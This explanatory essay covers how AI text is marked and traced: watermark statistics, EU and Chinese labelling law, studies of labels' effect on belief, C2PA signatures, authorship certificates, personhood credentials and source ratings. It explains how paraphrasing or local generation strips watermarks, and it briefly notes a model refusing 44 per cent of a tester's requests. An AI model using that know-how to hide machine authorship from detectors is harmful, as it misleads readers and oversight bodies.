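A reader who can't check a claim needs evidence of where it came from, and text written since 2022 rarely carries any. AI companies can supply some by marking what their models write, or a trusted organisation can vouch for human authors or reliable sources. Marking has spread faster because European Union law has required it of new AI systems since August 2026 and of older ones since December. But a mark shows only that a company's model probably handled the text, and rewriting removes it. Vouching for authors is also limited, since a real person can paste in machine text. Lists of reliable sources help more in a factual dispute because they deal with accuracy, but both sides have to trust whoever keeps the list.

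### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the best-known version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks one at random, favouring high scores. With the watermark, the program uses the preceding tokens to seed a random number generator, which puts part of the vocabulary on a "green" list. It then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. When several words would fit, the program picks green ones more often than chance would predict, but when only one fits, its score is so far ahead that the bonus makes no difference.

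Anyone who can recreate the lists can count the green tokens in a text. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test:

z = (green tokens − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here *T* is the length of the text in tokens and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-word passage contains 130 green words. A person who knew nothing about the lists would use about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07. The score is (130 − 100) / 7.07, or 4.2 standard deviations above the average. About one passage in 75,000 would contain that many by chance.

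The bonus slightly distorts what the model writes, but newer methods avoid this on average. Li Xiang, first author of the paper on OpenAI's textGrain watermark, gave *China Science Daily* the example of a sentence about the weather that could equally well end in "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 per cent, and the other half lower it to 30. The average chance stays at 50 per cent, but someone who knows which key the company used can still look for the pattern. Google's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic has adapted for Claude, also leaves the odds unchanged on average. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Google found no significant difference in users' ratings when it watermarked some of its Gemini chatbot's answers.

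### How editing removes the pattern

A word's colour depends on the words before it, so replacing one word can also change the colours of the words that follow. Suppose the green list depends on the four preceding words and an editor replaces a tenth of the words in the example at random. A word still contributes to the pattern only if it and the four before it are unchanged, and the probability of that is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. The expected excess of green words falls from 30 to about 18, and the score from 4.2 to 2.5. If the editor replaces a quarter of the words, the score falls to 1.0, which about one human passage in six would reach by chance.

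OpenAI's own tests show a similarly steep drop. *China Science Daily* reports that textGrain's detection rate on 400-token passages fell from 92 to 66 per cent when testers replaced 10 per cent of the words with synonyms, and to 17 per cent when they replaced 25 per cent. Passage length also affects detection. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector caught about 80 per cent of unedited 200-token passages with a target of 1 per cent false positives.

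Goedecke, a software engineer, points out that even a fairly weak model without a watermark can paraphrase watermarked text and remove the mark. Many companies publish such models for anyone to download. The program that picks a model's words also adds the watermark, so people who run a model on their own computer can leave that step out. Watermarks therefore work best for identifying text from people who aren't trying to hide that a machine wrote it.

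They are also weakest on the sentences that most often need checking. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where "Mathematica" is the only correct next word, so the watermark has no word choice to alter. Dates, names and statistics leave equally little choice. The European code of practice on marking also exempts outputs shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, so a brief false claim about a census could go unmarked.

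Detection also varies across the EU's 24 official languages. OpenAI detected 69 per cent of watermarked answers in Spanish but only 42 per cent in Romanian. The company can strengthen the watermark in languages where detection is poor.

### What a detected watermark proves

A detected watermark is evidence that a particular company's model processed the text at some point, but it doesn't show how much the model wrote. If a Korean scientist writes a paper in Korean and has Claude translate it, the model chooses every English word and the whole paper carries the mark, just as it would if Claude had made up the findings. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy their own drafts could mark them as AI text. Anthropic replies that correcting only grammar and punctuation usually changes too few words for the watermark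 to be detectable.

Someone could also falsify one figure in a watermarked paragraph by hand. Most of the watermark would survive, so the false figure would seem to come from the model.

If a detector finds no mark, that proves very little, because the text may be too short or too heavily edited, or another company's model may have written it. Each company has its own key, so a thorough check means asking every company separately. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human texts, and their mistakes were independent, a human author would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one flag. A lower false-positive rate would reduce that risk. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French company Mistral on December 2, 2026, reports that the company's new watermark can be detected 91 to 95 per cent of the time with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

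Most people can't run these checks. OpenAI accepts applications for its text detector only from research, academic and similar institutions. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* offers access to a wider group that includes regulators, journalists and fact-checkers. These limits make sense because anyone with free access could keep editing a text until the detector stopped flagging it. But they also prevent most people from using the detectors to settle a disagreement about a text.

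Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a watermark exists. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) reports that ten versions of a published test found no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic says it marks. In the test, a model copies a string of digits and then chooses one of four words, and the tester checks whether the choice shifts with the digits. SynthID doesn't mark a word if the same context has appeared before. If Anthropic's version also counts the user's prompt, it would leave the tested word unmarked.

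A redesigned test found a shift in Fable and none in two Claude models that Anthropic wasn't marking at the time. But Fable refused 44 per cent of the requests, unevenly enough to break the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, and an unmarked model from another company showed an equally large shift. When Anthropic later began marking the two Claude models, one of them developed the same shift. A watermark is therefore the most likely explanation, but only someone with the key can confirm it.

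Text watermarking has spread quickly. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* found that Google marked its models' text while Anthropic and OpenAI did not. OpenAI had held back partly because it feared that watermarks would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. A year later, Anthropic marks text from both its new and older models worldwide. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, and businesses that build on its models can choose whether to turn the watermark on. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations".

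### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. It also requires people and organisations that use those systems to tell readers that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The think tank CEPA says these matters include politics, public health, security and the economy. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises that ordinary marketing and private messages to clients don't automatically count.

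A broad exception removes the duty to tell readers if a person has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The exception doesn't affect the provider's watermark, so a newspaper article may contain an invisible watermark without a notice to readers.

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026, but an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, gave AI systems already on the market more time to start marking their output. The regulation entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm COBALT. The *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, gives December 2, 2026 as the end of that extra time. The marking duty now covers both old and new systems.

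The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on June 10 to explain how companies can comply with the EU AI Act's transparency rules. The code asks for several layers of marking, including signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Anthropic counts about 190 signatories, and Massin confirmed in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026) that Google is one of them. Companies that haven't signed still have to obey the law.

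A study of marking methods prepared for the European Commission in May (European Commission, 2026) set five requirements. A method should distinguish machine text from human text, survive editing, work consistently and resist forgery, be easy for outsiders to use, and work across different companies' systems. The study describes existing techniques as promising but in need of further work. The last requirement is the furthest from being met because each company keeps its own key.

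The editorial exception makes sense because readers can hold a named publisher responsible for mistakes. But it means that an unlabelled article could be human writing, reviewed machine text, text on a subject the law doesn't cover, or a violation. The exception's effect depends heavily on how carefully an editor has to read for it to count as review. Publishers have little incentive to label text when they could claim the exception. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, quoted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it.

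American newspapers have no duty to disclose AI-generated text. When Russell and colleagues read 100 newspaper articles that a detector had flagged as AI-generated, only five disclosed the use of AI. California's transparency law won't change this, because it covers images, video and audio but not text.

### China's visible labels

China went further on September 1, 2025, with rules that require two labels on AI-generated text. One is visible and appears at the beginning, at the end or in a suitable place in the middle. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and show users a notice if they find it. If it is missing but the person posting says AI made the content, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform itself finds signs of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated.

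These three grades are more accurate than a simple yes or no, but they depend on labels that are easy to lose. A user can delete the words "AI-generated" before posting, and copying text into a message strips its metadata. The rules forbid people to remove labels, but they let a provider supply text without a visible label to users who ask for it and accept responsibility for labelling, provided it keeps a record for six months.

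There is little evidence on compliance. China's internet regulator has announced penalties against thousands of accounts for posting unlabelled AI content, so it does enforce the rules, but the number of penalties doesn't show how many unlabelled posts it missed. To measure compliance, researchers would have to post machine-written text of known origin and count how much of it the platforms labelled.

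### What labels do to belief

Labels tend to make readers more doubtful of both true and false claims. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" lowered belief in it whether or not it was true, and whether a person or a model had written it. The drop was about a third as large as when a headline was labelled false. Participants mostly assumed that "AI-generated" meant a model had written the headline without human supervision.

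A label that makes readers trust machine-generated text less helps only if most of the labelled text is wrong. If nine out of ten labelled articles are accurate, a reader who trusts each of them slightly less judges nine less accurately and one more accurately.

Labels seem even less effective against persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans machine-written arguments about public policy. They told some people that an AI had written the argument, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinions by 9.7 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between the groups. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. In the British experiment described earlier, an AI label also had little effect on support for a policy.

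The label in the American study didn't lower people's judgments of accuracy either, but the labels on the headlines did. This may be because readers can judge the argument in a longer message but have little except the source by which to judge a headline.

Labelling some machine text can also make unlabelled text look more trustworthy. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting fact-check warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. The same could easily happen with AI labels. Suppose half of 1,000 articles are machine-written and publishers label 60 per cent of those. Of the 700 unlabelled articles, 200 are still machine-written, so a reader who takes them all for human work is wrong about 29 per cent of them.

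A more promising approach is to list an article's sources alongside the AI label. Toff and Simon tested this in *"Or they could just not use it?"*, an experiment with 1,483 Americans. People trusted news less when told that AI had produced it, but most of that loss disappeared when the article also listed its sources. Readers apparently cared less about who wrote the article once they could see what it was based on. A list of sources would also be useful to readers of human-written articles.

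### Signed files and the C2PA standard

Content Credentials work by vouching for files. A camera, editing program or AI tool attaches a signed record of where a file came from and what happened to it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, sets the standard. Signing takes four steps:

1. The tool records facts about the file, such as which program made it, when, and what edits followed.
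2. It calculates a hash of the content, the kind of short code that archivists use to show that a document hasn't changed.
3. It combines the records and the hash into a manifest and signs it with a private key. Nobody without that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with a matching public key.
4. It attaches the signed manifest to the file, together with a certificate that identifies the signer.

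A reader's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. It then looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's trust list of accepted issuers. Without such a list, a forger could sign a fake with a home-made certificate in the name of a famous newspaper. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest that refers to the old one.

A valid signature proves that a particular signer vouched for this exact file, but not that its contents are true. The signer's equipment may also be faulty. In 2025 a photographer found that one of Nikon's cameras could be made to sign a picture it hadn't taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued.

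More often, the record gets lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) notes that uploads, screenshots and file format changes can remove it. Even when it survives, platforms may not show it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real.

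Manifests work less well for plain text. A PDF can hold a manifest, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now sign some of the files their tools create. But a person who copies a paragraph from the PDF into an email leaves the manifest behind, and its hash wouldn't match the paragraph anyway, because it covers the whole file. A watermark stays with copied words but, unlike a manifest, can't show who made the text or when.

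In late 2026, Content Credentials are common in AI image tools and available in some cameras, but they do little to settle disputes about text. They would help most with official documents that people share as whole files, such as a ministry's statistical report or a court judgment. A reader could confirm that the report came from the ministry, which often matters more than whether an official used a model to draft it.

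### Certificates of human authorship

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, opened its Human Authored register in January 2025. Authors declare that a person wrote the text of their book and sign a licence to put the Guild's logo on it. The Guild lists the book in a public database. The register's rules allow small uses of AI, such as checking spelling and grammar.

The Guild takes the author's word and doesn't inspect drafts or watch anyone write. Its rights over the logo let it withdraw the licence from an author who lied and take legal action over misuse. The certificate therefore proves that an identifiable person made a promise and could face some consequences for breaking it.

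The value of the promise depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the logo brings in $1,000 of extra sales and exposure would cost the author $10,000. A dishonest author who cares only about money will lie unless the chance of exposure is above 10 per cent. Detectors can raise suspicion but can't prove a case, and an author who retypes and edits a model's draft leaves little evidence. Honest authors may still value the register as a way to make a public commitment. Under Spence's theory of signals, though, the certificate is a weak signal because a liar can obtain it almost as easily as anyone else.

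The register began with Guild members and books by a single author, so it covers a small part of the market. It is also more useful for novels and memoirs, whose buyers want to know that the person on the cover wrote the book, than for reference works. A reader of a medical handbook mainly wants the doses to be correct.

### Proving that each account belongs to a different person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an issuer, such as a government, should check that someone is a real person and hasn't already received a credential before issuing one. The holder could then prove to any website that they have a credential without revealing who they are.

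The scheme has two requirements. An issuer may give each person only one credential, and neither websites nor the issuer should be able to trace what a person does with it, even if they share their records. A simplified version shows how both are possible. The person's phone stores a secret number that the issuer has approved without seeing it. To join a site, the phone calculates:

```
pseudonym = hash(secret + site name)
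```

It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the pseudonym comes from an approved secret without revealing anything else about the secret. A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given site, so they can't open a second account there or return after a ban. They get a different pseudonym on each site, and nobody can tell that these pseudonyms belong to the same person.

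Credentials for human authors would solve some problems that labels can't. One person with a language model can run 1,000 accounts that appear to agree, but with credentials those accounts would count as one person. Credentials could also make limits on volume harder to evade. An author can get around arXiv's cap of two submissions a month by opening more accounts, but a credential would tie the cap to the person.

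A verified person can still paste in machine text, because a credential shows only that a human controls the account. People can also sell or rent out their credentials, or have them stolen. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials should expire and that holders should sometimes have to prove again that the credentials are theirs. They also want several issuers, so that no single one can shut people out. But someone with credentials from five issuers could then open five accounts on a site, unless it accepts only one of those issuers.

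World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, runs the largest working system of this kind. It scans people's irises to check that they haven't signed up before, and it has enrolled millions. Data protection authorities in several places, including Spain and Hong Kong, have ordered it to stop collecting scans. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found it unnecessary and excessive to collect images of people's faces and irises. Spain's authority cited complaints that the company had given people too little information, collected data from minors and not let people withdraw consent.

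### Rating sources by their record

Some registries rate publishers, regardless of who or what wrote the text. Of these, English Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources has the most direct effect on a shared reference work. Volunteers debate a source in public, and others summarise the result as generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between. Software can block links to the worst sources or warn editors who try to cite them. Each entry links to the debates behind it, so a reader who disagrees can see the reasons and argue for a change.

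Wikipedia's list of source ratings can deal with machine text without detecting it. The technology site CNET quietly began publishing AI-written articles in November 2022, and later corrected 41 of the 77. Wikipedia's editors now rate CNET by date, treating its older articles as generally reliable but not those from November 2022 onwards. If they had judged articles only by whether a machine wrote them, they would have treated the 36 that needed no correction the same as the 41 that did, and would have missed equally careless articles by people.

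Ratings of whole publications are crude, though. A good newspaper can print a bad article, and a website can keep its reputation after it changes owners. The list also covers few sources. In the comparison with Grokipedia, only about 16 per cent of Wikipedia's citations were to sources its editors had rated generally reliable or generally unreliable. Local newspapers, specialist journals and most publications in smaller languages never come up often enough to get an entry.

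The Journalism Trust Initiative, started by Reporters Without Borders, uses a formal standard for news outlets. An outlet answers questions about its owners, editorial rules, correction of mistakes and use of automated tools. It publishes the answers and can then pay an independent auditor to check them. About 2,000 outlets had joined by 2025, but far fewer had completed an audit.

The standard covers an outlet's procedures and doesn't measure how often the outlet is wrong. An outlet with an excellent corrections policy could still make many mistakes. But readers can complain under the published policy and see whether the outlet follows it. The standard is also harder to accuse of political bias than a list of verdicts, since it doesn't depend on what an outlet's articles say.

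Ratings may do more for editors than for ordinary readers. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (Aslett et al., 2022) reports an experiment in which some of the 3,337 American participants installed a browser extension that showed NewsGuard's ratings of news sites. On average, people neither moved to better sources nor became less likely to believe false claims, although those who read the most unreliable news improved somewhat. Wikipedia's editors, by contrast, apply its list when they write articles, so readers benefit from the list without seeing it.

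### Who keeps the lists and who is left off

Every registry gives someone the power to exclude people, and others will put pressure on whoever holds it. In October 2025 the American senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation alleging left-wing bias, and his complaints included Wikipedia's source ratings. Critics may be right about particular ratings, and only a small share of editors work on policy, which is a weakness. Wikipedia's best protection is that its debates are public, while C2PA's members and AI companies make most of their decisions in private. Several competing lists would be harder for one group to control than a single list, but each side in a dispute might then choose a list that suits it.

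Personhood credentials pose the most serious problem of exclusion. The World Bank estimates that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity, and many of them speak languages with little reliable text online. If Wikipedia required a passport-based credential, it would keep out some of the contributors it most needs. It would also frighten away people who edit anonymously because their government might punish them. Cryptography can hide how they use a credential, but the issuer still knows who applied for one.

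Watermarks raise fewer privacy concerns if every user shares the same key. A company could instead give each account its own key and trace leaked documents to the person who generated them. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, but outsiders who struggle to confirm that the watermark exists can't easily check that claim either.

The cost of certification falls hardest on small publishers. A national newspaper can pay for an audit, a signing certificate and someone to manage both, but a village news site run by two people probably can't. If search engines or chatbots began to favour certified sources, the village site would lose readers even if it was as accurate as before. Charging publishers by size or letting small outlets share an audit would reduce the problem. It would also help if search engines and chatbots didn't count a missing certificate against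 a site.

The benefits justify some of these drawbacks, but they vary by task. Watermarks help estimate how much text a company's models produce, and they let developers filter some of it out of training data, where an occasional miss does little harm. Personhood credentials suit voting and limits on submissions, where the number of people matters and nobody needs to know their names. Signatures suit official documents. For a disputed fact in an article, a link to a source with a good record is more useful than any of these, because a reader can open it and look for the claim.
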